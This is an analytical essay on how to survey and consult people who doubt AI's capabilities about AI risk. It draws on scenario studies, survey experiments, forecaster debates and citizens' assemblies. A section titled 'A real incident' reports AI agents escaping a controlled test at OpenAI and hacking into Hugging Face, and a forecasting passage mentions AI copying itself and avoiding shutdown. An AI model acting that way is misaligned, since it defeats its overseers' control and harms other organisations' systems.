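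Doubters could recognise the future in the last scenario. Some participants found it realistic because earlier waves of hype had come to nothing, while others thought society would keep pushing for the next big thing. The group also discussed the dangers of the Knife's Edge scenario in detail, although members disagreed about whether it would happen. This is mildly encouraging evidence that people will consider a future they doubt, but GO-Science reports the views of the group as a whole, so the doubters may have said little.

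Participants liked the "AI Disappoints" scenario best, possibly because it was safe rather than because its AI was weak. Some called it ideal for its high safety and tight constraints. None of the five scenarios described AI that was both very weak and unsafe, so participants who feared an incompetent hospital system more than a highly capable one had no scenario that matched their fear.

A vignette experiment can separate the effect of an AI's capability from the effect of inspection. Researchers could write four versions of a story about AI in a hospital. In two, the AI runs the wards without help, and in the other two, it needs constant supervision. One version in each pair says that independent inspectors have tested the AI, and the other says that nobody has. Each respondent reads one version and estimates the chance of serious harm. Suppose, as a hypothetical result, that the average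 estimate for the capable AI is 45% without inspection and 15% with it, and the average for the weaker AI is 20% without and 10% with. Inspection would then reduce the perceived risk by 30 percentage points for the capable AI but only 10 for the weaker one, which would suggest that people's fear of capable AI depends heavily on whether it has been inspected. Because each respondent reads only one story, the experiment cannot show how any one person would have responded to the other three.

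The government's newer scenarios come closer to this design. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) has two futures in which progress slows. Security measures contain most harms in "Slow Burn" but have trouble containing many in "Open Frontier", which describes the weak but dangerous AI that the first set lacked. GO-Science replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because it now considers AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even if existing systems hardly improved, it reasons, companies could find new uses for them.

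That judgement is reasonable in work for policymakers, who need to prepare for plausible futures, but it is more awkward in a public consultation. Someone who still expects AI to disappoint would find that the organisers had already excluded her forecast. They could restore it and, if most of the experts they consulted think it unlikely, say so openly.

The Ipsos dialogue avoided asking participants to accept an outside premise by having them help write the scenarios. For each of six areas of life, they discussed an imaginary user of AI and said what they expected in two, five and ten years. Seaman and colleagues then turned their views into draft scenarios, but these could contain only what participants already thought possible. In the home, for example, they expected little change within five years beyond easier and more capable devices, and saw human-like conversation with an assistant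 as a prospect in ten years. This method is good for learning what doubters expect, but it reveals almost nothing about how they would judge AI with capabilities they doubt.

A scenario can also influence people's answers, because a well-told story makes an event seem more likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although the first event includes the second.

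Thinks told participants at the start that the scenarios focused on risks, and reminded them throughout that more positive futures were possible. GO-Science still concludes that the design probably influenced participants, since they found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. It adds that participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they read any of the scenarios. That earlier response is the best evidence against the objection that the scenarios caused the concern, because without it nobody could tell how much they contributed. Organisers can also ask participants how likely they think each capability is before handing out the scenarios, and describe the dull futures in as much detail as the frightening ones.

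### The nanotechnology precedent

People have had to judge a largely hypothetical technology before. In 2003, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Newspapers had picked up the idea of "grey goo", a disaster in which tiny machines might copy themselves until they consumed the planet. In their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the academies concluded that such machines were too distant a prospect to need regulation. In a survey for the report, only 29% of people had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could define it. The academies still recommended early public discussion, before the important decisions were made.

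Later workshops suggested that people could discuss the subject sensibly if the organisers were specific. *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues, 2009) describes workshops in Britain and the United States. Participants viewed energy uses more favourably than health and human enhancement uses, and their views varied more by use than by country. A single question about "nanotechnology" would have combined two opinions. A question about "advanced AI" can do the same if some respondents think of cancer research and others of weapons.

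*If and Then* (2007), by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, criticizes speculative writing on nanotechnology. Such writing often begins with a bare possibility and then describes consequences that seem to demand attention now. Nordmann argued that by the end, readers have forgotten the "if" and treat the possibility as a fact, while they neglect the problems in front of them. The bookkeeper's answer could easily be misread in the same way. She said that AI would be very dangerous if it could do something she considers impossible, and a newspaper might report that she thinks AI is very dangerous. Researchers can make this less likely by publishing the conditional figure only alongside how likely respondents thought the capability was. Asking about a future without the capability also keeps present problems in view.

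The history of nanotechnology is also a reason to doubt that people's views of a hypothetical technology will last. Self-replicating machines never appeared, so nobody can check whether opinions of them would have changed if they had. Most people encountered nanotechnology in products such as sunscreen and, from late 2020, in some Covid vaccines, which use tiny fatty particles to carry their active ingredient into cells. The public dispute over those vaccines was mostly about matters other than nanotechnology, such as side effects and compulsion. Survey respondents who consider a technology years before it exists have to judge it without knowing who will make it, what it will cost or what political arguments it will cause.

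People would have better-informed opinions if interviewers waited until the capability existed, but by then somebody would already have decided to build it. Some parts of a hypothetical opinion may also last longer than others. The bookkeeper might abandon her estimate of one in two during her first week beside a machine that can run the office, but she might well keep her reason for it, that nobody at the firm would know how to check the machine's work. An interviewer should therefore record her reasons along with her number, and ask what would change her mind. If the government passes the safety-test law that she and the nurse both accepted, the law may go unused for 15 years, so ministers should ask the public again before it takes effect.

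## How information and events change sceptics' answers

Sceptics who are asked what would change their minds have to predict how they would react to something that hasn't happened. Researchers can test these predictions by showing people a forecast or an argument, giving them an AI to work with or telling them about an accident, and then seeing whether their answers change.

A changed answer does not reveal which belief has changed, though. Person A from the worked example thought capability C unlikely but very dangerous, and put the total risk at 5.9%. Suppose A goes to a lecture and afterwards says 10.8%. A may now think C twice as likely as before:

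0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.108

Or A may still put P(C) at 10% but have become almost certain that C would lead to disaster:

0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.108

A higher P(C) means that A doubts AI's capabilities less, whereas a higher P(H|C) means only that A is more frightened of something A still doesn't expect. Most researchers who have tested the effects of information asked about worry, total risk or policy, so they can show that people's answers changed but can seldom show why.

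### Forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do something should directly affect people's doubts about its capabilities. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested forecasts on 2,440 American adults. They gave a control group no date. Everyone else read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace people in jobs from legal clerk to nurse, in a randomly assigned year (2026, 2030 or 2060). Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and reported how worried they were and which policies they supported.

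According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more favourable to a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading a forecast raised worry about technological unemployment but did not change support for any policy. UC Merced, Menon's university, describes the extra worry as modest in its news article *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), and adds that people did not meaningfully change their views on when jobs would disappear.

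When the forecasts were considered separately, only the one for 2060 produced a statistically significant increase in worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a claim of imminent upheaval. That may be right, but two forecasts with almost equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", but respondents who gave little weight to the 2026 forecast were justified, because as of late 2026 no AI can do all of a nurse's or a teacher's job.

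Some people may also have changed their minds without this showing in the averages. If someone who had answered "never" and someone who had expected AI in 2035 both believe a forecast of 2060, the first moves her date earlier and the second moves hers later, so the changes partly cancel out. To learn how forecasts affect capability doubters, a researcher would have to ask for people's own dates first and then analyse those who said "never" separately. The experiment also concerned jobs, and a person can remain calm about her job for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

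Giving a date may be too weak to make a distant event feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger method on two subjects unrelated to AI risk: cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives after the event, in which they might, for example, wait 14 months to see a specialist. Others read a ready-made story or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

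The personal story made the two risks feel closer than the ready-made one did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. That is enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Compared with irrelevant writing, the rise in support for science funding was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. But they used different policy questions in the two experiments, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

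Making a risk feel close is therefore an unreliable way to change what people want done about it. It also has little bearing on whether they have good reason to expect the risk. Someone could finish the exercise able to imagine a morning without satellites vividly, but have learned nothing about how likely that is.

### Arguments about risk

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms or about its benefits. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that the catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about problems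 such as bias and disinformation. Participants worried more about present harms throughout.

The experiments were large and preregistered, so the result is fairly secure. It is evidence against the idea that individuals become distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, however, that it leaves open whether governments and funding bodies do. The result also provides little evidence about doubt, because a headline asserts a danger without giving much reason to believe in it, and people who report more "concern" do not necessarily think a catastrophe is more likely.

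In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people more to read and asked more specific questions. Their main experiment found little difference in views between people who read texts describing AI in human terms and people who read texts that did not. They also asked 97 Americans questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles on the catastrophic risks of AI. One of the articles compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

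After reading the packet, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues also combined six questions about AI replacing people, including whether it will be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. On this measure, the data fitted "no change" about seven times better than "some change". The packet may therefore have made people think worse of AI without making them think it more capable.

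The evidence for that is tentative. Some of the six questions asked whether people would *prefer* an AI doctor or teacher, which is a different matter, and the results for the individual questions were inconclusive. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so confidence may have fallen partly because the later questions invited more pessimistic answers. The question about society did not have this problem, and it produced by far the strongest evidence of change. Hou and colleagues did not compare these 97 readers with the groups that read neutral texts, but others could do so using the published data.

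#### An evening at Harvard

A live speaker may persuade people more than a packet. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the subject with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience then asked questions.

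*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates how much the audience moved. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers treated each answer as the middle of its range, so the median jumped 20 points when it crossed from the 40–60% range into the 60–80% range. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer and six gave a lower one.

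| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave the same answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares conclude that people new to the arguments are the most likely to change their minds. This is plausible, but the survey didn't ask people how familiar they were with the arguments until after the talk. Listeners who had just been surprised by an argument might have been more likely to say they had known little before.

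There was no control group, and people who chose to attend a talk on a book with that title were not typical doubters. Before the talk, 57% of them already put the risk at 40% or higher. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have raised their answers out of politeness to the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares also helped assess the effect of his own talk. The survey had no question about AI's capabilities, so it is unclear whether listeners who raised their answers had come to expect stronger AI, less control over it, or both.

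#### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer test in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours.

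The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with some of the concerned group's changes, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

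Capability doubt was not the main obstacle. The median sceptic put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If C is powerful AI, the formula puts an upper limit on how dangerous each group thought it. Even if all of the risk came through C, P(H|C) would be:

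Sceptics: 0.0012 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Concerned: 0.20 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.23, or 23%

These figures are rough because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. The groups agreed about C but differed greatly about what would follow from it.

Some of the same sceptics would count as capability doubters if C were more demanding. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave a median of 2450.

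Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. One of the best tests the groups could devise was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet learning the answer would be expected to close only about one point of the 23-point gap between the groups.

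The project had 22 participants, all chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how ordinary sceptics would respond to eight weeks of debate. But it does show that a person can understand an argument, discuss it for 80 hours and still reject it. Many of the sceptics still considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

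### Using AI

Many people who doubt AI have used it only a little, so practical experience might change their minds. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain with ChatGPT accounts for *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). All of them did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated document. The researchers told 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and the rest not to.

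Those who used it were no more likely to expect technology to replace them within five years. They were also seven to ten percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some uses of AI.

Some people may have reached that view because they found ChatGPT too unimpressive to threaten anyone, and others because they found it impressive but helpful rather than threatening. Haslberger and colleagues favour an explanation like the second, because the vast majority of users rated ChatGPT as useful. If they are right, using AI can make people think more highly of its abilities while worrying less about its dangers. But the researchers did not ask what people thought AI would eventually be able to do.

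The results also differed by education, which the overall figures don't show. Among people without a degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job to someone better with technology, compared with 6% of those who worked without it. Among graduates, the figures were 8% and 11%, a difference that could be due to chance.

All the participants had an account, so they were not strictly novices, but 23% said they never used it. Men were over-represented. The tasks suited a chatbot, and participants used a 2023 version. Most importantly, how well a chatbot tidies an email is weak evidence about AI that could run a company. The bookkeeper would learn more from trying a current system on her own invoices, though she would still be learning only about present AI. If it got them wrong again, she would have a better reason for her doubt than before.

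Experience of AI may have even less effect on people's views when the AI is making decisions about them. In February 2023, researchers began a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online jobs. They told some American workers that an algorithm had decided who would get the better-paid of two tasks, and told others that a member of staff had decided. Several days after the work, they surveyed the workers under a different employer's name, asking whether governments should use algorithms to make decisions about matters such as parole, policing and food aid. About 1,500 people completed this last survey.

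Workers managed by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on algorithms in government did not change, even if the algorithm had turned them down. Their views did change with what they read on the job, which was to rate eight expert comments. The researchers varied whether most of these were favourable to AI, unfavourable to it or about fashion. Compared with people who read about fashion, readers of favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and readers of unfavourable comments were eight points less likely.

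People who were initially wary of algorithms also became more favourable after reading the favourable comments, so they were not simply dismissing views they disagreed with. The changes were still there four to seven days later, although they were small overall and close to zero on parole. The experiment did not cover catastrophe, and only 15% of participants were familiar with ChatGPT, which was then new. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that people will form a view on governing AI just by encountering more of it.

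### A real incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

The incident bears on both kinds of doubt because it showed that agents could break into a company's systems, which some people may have thought beyond them, and that their makers had failed to contain them. By the earlier arithmetic, news about danger should affect the nurse more than the bookkeeper, because he already expects powerful AI and has been counting on people to control it. The bookkeeper, who has seen OpenAI's chatbot misread invoices, might conclude that the company runs its tests badly too.

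Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how some Americans reacted when they heard about it. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious held dial-test focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August.

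The July script used warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported all six safeguards in the script whether or not they feared a catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter controls on chip exports.

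In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and dangers that earlier groups had regarded as scaremongering now seemed plausible. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizeable. It had expected to win people over by starting with familiar worries, such as jobs and privacy, and had not foreseen needing a real incident.

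This fits what the sceptical forecasters said in 2023, that demonstrations would sway them more than theory. But the evidence comes from message testing with small groups, and the two scripts differed in several ways. Engagious removed three executives whom conservatives had not found convincing, so any replacement might have done better. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script included an admission that the dangers sound like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films. A survey experiment could isolate the incident's effect by randomly assigning people to hear the same script with or without it. A third group could hear about an AI that caused harm through incompetence, to show whether people were reacting to the agents' skill or just to something having gone wrong.

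Engagious also tested a script that promised great benefits from AI, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, longevity and food. Doubt about what AI can do may depend on the task. The same person might accept that AI will break into computers but not believe that it will cure diseases. A pollster who asks about "AI's capabilities" in general would miss these differences.

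National polls cannot isolate the incident's effect either. The Straits Times reports that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. A poll of 1,277 people can easily be off by that much, and between the two polls a researcher also resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

### Jobs and children, or extinction?

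The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI, argues that campaigners should mostly avoid talking about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Warnings about jobs and children do not have these disadvantages. They also do not require people to believe in advanced AI, so they may reach capability doubters whom warnings about superintelligence would not.

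Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

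The ranking is good evidence of which messages people prefer when they have to choose, and it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms. But the method compares messages only with one another, so one would have come last even if all 18 had convinced every respondent. Three sentences are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. A single unpopular message can lower a theme's average, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health.

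No one in the test signed a petition or wrote to a politician. In Seismic's own focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The forecasts in Menon and Zhang's study similarly raised worry about jobs without raising support for any policy.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion and policy on nuclear war. But they argue that audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is the explanation, the lack of a real example is a bigger obstacle than the scale of the danger. Engagious's August groups suggest that campaigners may now have such an example.

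Seismic expects everyday worries about jobs and children to create demand for measures against AI's larger risks, but even a successful campaign about those worries might not have this effect. A parent who fears that a chatbot will befriend her son may be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing to restrain a superintelligence. If such a campaign raised support for "regulating AI" in polls, that would not show that people had become more worried about advanced AI, or less doubtful that it will exist.

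### Informing and persuading

Engagious and Seismic were looking for effective messages, which is a reasonable aim for a campaign. A researcher who wants to learn what sceptics think has to give them what they need to judge the question, without trying to steer their answers. A campaigner and a researcher can use the same true story, but they differ mainly in how they choose it and what they leave out.

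Suppose AI agents break out of their tests either 2% or 0.2% of the time, and a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance that the higher rate is right. A researcher picks one test at random and finds that the agent broke out. This result is ten times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the respondent should multiply her odds on the higher rate by ten, from 1:4 to 10:4, which raises her estimate from 20% to about 71%.

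Now suppose a campaigner searches the records of 1,000 such tests for a breakout to put in a leaflet. If breakouts are frequent, he is almost certain to find one. If they are rare, he still has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, if the tests are independent). The leaflet should therefore raise her estimate only from 20% to about 22%. She may hear the same story in both cases, but she cannot know how much weight to give it unless somebody tells her how many tests there were and how the campaigner chose this one.

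A hand-picked case can still show that something is possible. If the bookkeeper says that no AI could break into a company, one genuine example proves her wrong, regardless of who found it or why. But she could not learn from it how often such break-ins happen, or what a far more capable system would do.

The same standard applies to reasons for doubt. A researcher who describes the Hugging Face incident to respondents should also give them something like OpenAI's figures on how often its agents fail at ordinary work. None of the survey experiments described here did so. Most tested whether people would become more worried or expect AI sooner, and few gave people much chance to become more doubtful for good reasons. Choosing balanced material is a larger problem for an assembly, where members have days rather than minutes, but even a two-sentence introduction to a poll question can bias the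 answers. Pollsters should publish such introductions with the results.

Researchers can check whether they have informed participants by testing their knowledge as well as asking their opinions. In earlier experiments by Zhang, which Haslberger and colleagues summarise, information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not the policies they wanted. A campaigner would call that a failure, but it is a good result for someone trying to inform the public, because people can learn a fact and reasonably decide that it does not change what the government should do.

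For sceptics in particular, researchers should ask the separate questions about capability and danger before and after presenting the new material, and again some weeks later. They should also include a control group. The bookkeeper might read about Hugging Face and OpenAI's failure rates, answer every factual question correctly and still say "never". A researcher should record her answer as an informed doubt and ask for her reasons.

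## Recruiting and briefing people who doubt AI

An assembly can record the bookkeeper's reasons only if she attends. She first has to open an invitation, reply to it, offer several days of her time and be selected by lottery. She could drop out at any of these stages, and her opinion of AI may affect whether she does.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 people

In November 2025, the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers recruited members using 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, balanced by age and sex. They wrote to each person with a link to a short questionnaire about AI, which also asked whether the person would attend all four days.

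| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | 100% |
| Completed the questionnaire | 734 | 10.5% |
| Volunteered for all four days | 177 | 2.5% |
| Took part | 40 | 0.6% |

The organisers chose at random whom to invite by letter and, later, which volunteers got a place. But recipients decided for themselves whether to volunteer, and 97.5% did not. EPFL AI Center blames the low response partly on short deadlines and partly on the technical subject, which may have discouraged people who felt they knew too little about AI. Someone who thinks AI is overrated has a further reason to ignore the letter. The organisers could add a sentence saying that they also want to hear from people who have never used AI or are unimpressed by it. To find out whether this attracts doubters, they could include the sentence in a random half of the letters and compare the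 replies.

Of the 734 people who completed the questionnaire, 44% had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers. Among those who gave their political position, 11% of respondents and 7% of volunteers were on the right. In addition, 17% of respondents came from the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is, compared with 27% of volunteers.

Organisers can correct such imbalances through stratification, which means setting a target for each group and adjusting people's chances in the lottery to meet it. The Swiss organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and also tried to balance the cantons. About 87 of the 177 volunteers had a university-level education, and 15 of them (17%) joined the assembly, compared with 25 of the other 90 (28%). The lottery was still random, but it gave people without degrees a better chance because too few of them had volunteered.

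The organisers could do this for education because they had asked about it. They had also asked how people felt about AI (37% of the 734 respondents were positive, 31% negative and 30% neutral), but they did not use the answers to select members. The report compares respondents, volunteers and members by education and politics but not by their views of AI. EPFL AI Center could presumably still make that comparison from the questionnaires. It would show whether doubters were less willing to give up four days, but it would not cover the views of the 6,266 people who never replied.

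Balancing a sample by age and sex does not ensure that it includes doubters. Suppose half of the women over 60 in a region think AI is overrated, but only the other half volunteer. The organisers can meet their target for women over 60 without recruiting any doubters among them. Age targets correct for attitude only as far as age predicts it, and age predicted it poorly in the polls described earlier.

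A target for members' attitudes to AI would help if enough doubters volunteer. If 40% of the people invited doubted AI's capabilities, and these doubters were half as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they would make up a quarter of the volunteers, or about 44 of 177. A lottery that ignored attitude would put about ten of them in an assembly of 40, when 16 would match the population. The organisers could easily find the other six among the remaining volunteers.

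### Selecting by attitude

Climate assemblies have already selected members partly by their attitudes to the topic. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to discuss how Britain should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions, sent 30,000 letters, a fifth of them to the most deprived areas, where the organisers expected fewer replies. People who wanted to take part answered a few questions about themselves and their attitudes. A computer selected 110 of them by seven criteria, including concern about climate change. The organisers used a national poll to set the target number of members at each level of concern.

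| Concern about climate change | UK population | Number that would match the population | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 57 | 54 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 37 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 6 | 3 |

The organisers slightly over-recruited from groups that were small or likely to drop out. As a result, the two least concerned groups together had 19 members, three more than their share of the population. But the firmest sceptics among them had only half the places they should have had. An AI assembly could easily miss a similar shortage if it counted people who think advanced AI unlikely together with people who think it impossible.

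*Details of jury recruitment* reports that nobody who answered the recruitment survey for a smaller British climate jury was "not at all concerned" about climate change. The organisers tried to compensate by recruiting extra people who were "not very" concerned, but one of them dropped out before the jury began. A lottery can select only from people who have volunteered, so organisers who find a group missing need to send more letters or telephone people before they draw the names.

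RSA's *What is a citizens' jury?* describes a 29-person jury on AI that the RSA, a British charity, ran in 2018 with DeepMind, an AI company. A recruitment agency looked for people with positive, neutral and negative attitudes to AI, and a mix of ages, regions and backgrounds. That was better than ignoring attitude, but the three categories do not separate doubt about AI's capability from worry about its risks. The bookkeeper might call her attitude negative because the chatbot makes mistakes, and so might someone who expects AI to take over the world. An agency could fill every "negative" place with people who fear superintelligence and leave her out.

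A recruitment form should therefore ask about capability and danger separately, as the rewritten poll questions about office work do. To set targets, the organisers would also need a national poll with the same wording, as Climate Assembly UK had for concern about climate change. They should set a separate target for each trait rather than for every combination, because four age groups, two sexes, three levels of education and four combinations of the two doubts would produce 96 types of person, far too many for an assembly of 40.

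Selecting people by attitude has disadvantages. A few may misreport their views to improve their chances of a place. Members who learn that they were chosen as doubters may feel obliged to keep doubting, so the organisers should keep each person's category private. Critics could also accuse the organisers of choosing the result by choosing the people, although Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected* reports that people considered assemblies more legitimate when organisers deliberately included those most affected, rather than relying entirely on a lottery. The researchers had expected the opposite. People may be less willing to accept places reserved for an opinion, though, because someone who has lost a home to flooding has a stronger claim to be heard than someone who doubts a forecast.

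Sceptics do not necessarily reject assemblies. *Climate assemblies and the public*, an analysis of Climate Assembly UK and its Scottish counterpart, found broad support for using assemblies in climate policy, including among some people who were not concerned about climate change. Few people had heard of either assembly, so this shows support for the idea rather than a judgement of how these two were run.

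### AI as the moderator

If the organisers want to use AI to summarise what people say or to moderate the discussion, they should say so in the invitation. Some people will then decide not to come.

To estimate how many, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of about six of 12 tasks involved in running an online discussion, such as choosing participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three descriptions said that AI would do the work, and the other three said that people would. The researchers assigned these at random. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

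When people were to do the work, 47.4% answered above the midpoint of the scale for interest in taking part, compared with 40.0% when AI was to do it. The share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%.

Interest fell by an average of 0.30 points on the seven-point scale. The fall was larger for some people than for others, and the table below gives estimates based on the published coefficients. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average, with the person's other views held at the average.

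| Respondent's view of AI | Fall in interest if low | Fall in interest if high |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI benefits society | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| How much risk AI poses to society | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| How far AI can develop human traits, such as humour, morals or consciousness | 0.45 | 0.15 |

People who saw great risks in AI were the most put off, but people who saw few benefits in it, or thought it could not develop human traits, were also put off more than average. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not ask what work AI can do, and a person could expect AI to run an office without expecting it to have a sense of humour. Still, the last row suggests that AI moderators may drive away people who doubt AI's capabilities as well as people who fear it, while people who see little risk would mind them less. General attitudes to technology made no difference, so asking about them would not help an organiser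 predict who would stay away.

The researchers also asked people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run discussion to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. "Distrust or fear" may combine people who think AI will summarise their views badly with people who think it will manipulate them. An OpenAI model sorted the explanations into categories, which some of the respondents would presumably have disliked.

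Respondents were answering about hypothetical discussions, and saying "not interested" in a survey has no consequences for them. They might change their minds after trying an AI moderator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch contrast their result with a 2024 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which participants sometimes preferred an AI mediator's output to that of human mediators. But those participants had already agreed to take part, and people who decline an invitation don't find out how good the moderator is.

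There is a good case for using AI in large consultations. A few human moderators cannot run hundreds of groups at once or read 50,000 comments carefully. AI translation could let organisers include people they would otherwise leave out because interpreters cost too much, although it works less well in languages with little written material to learn from. Germans accepted AI fact-checkers about as readily as human ones. They objected most to AI summarising, highlighting and organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising uses.

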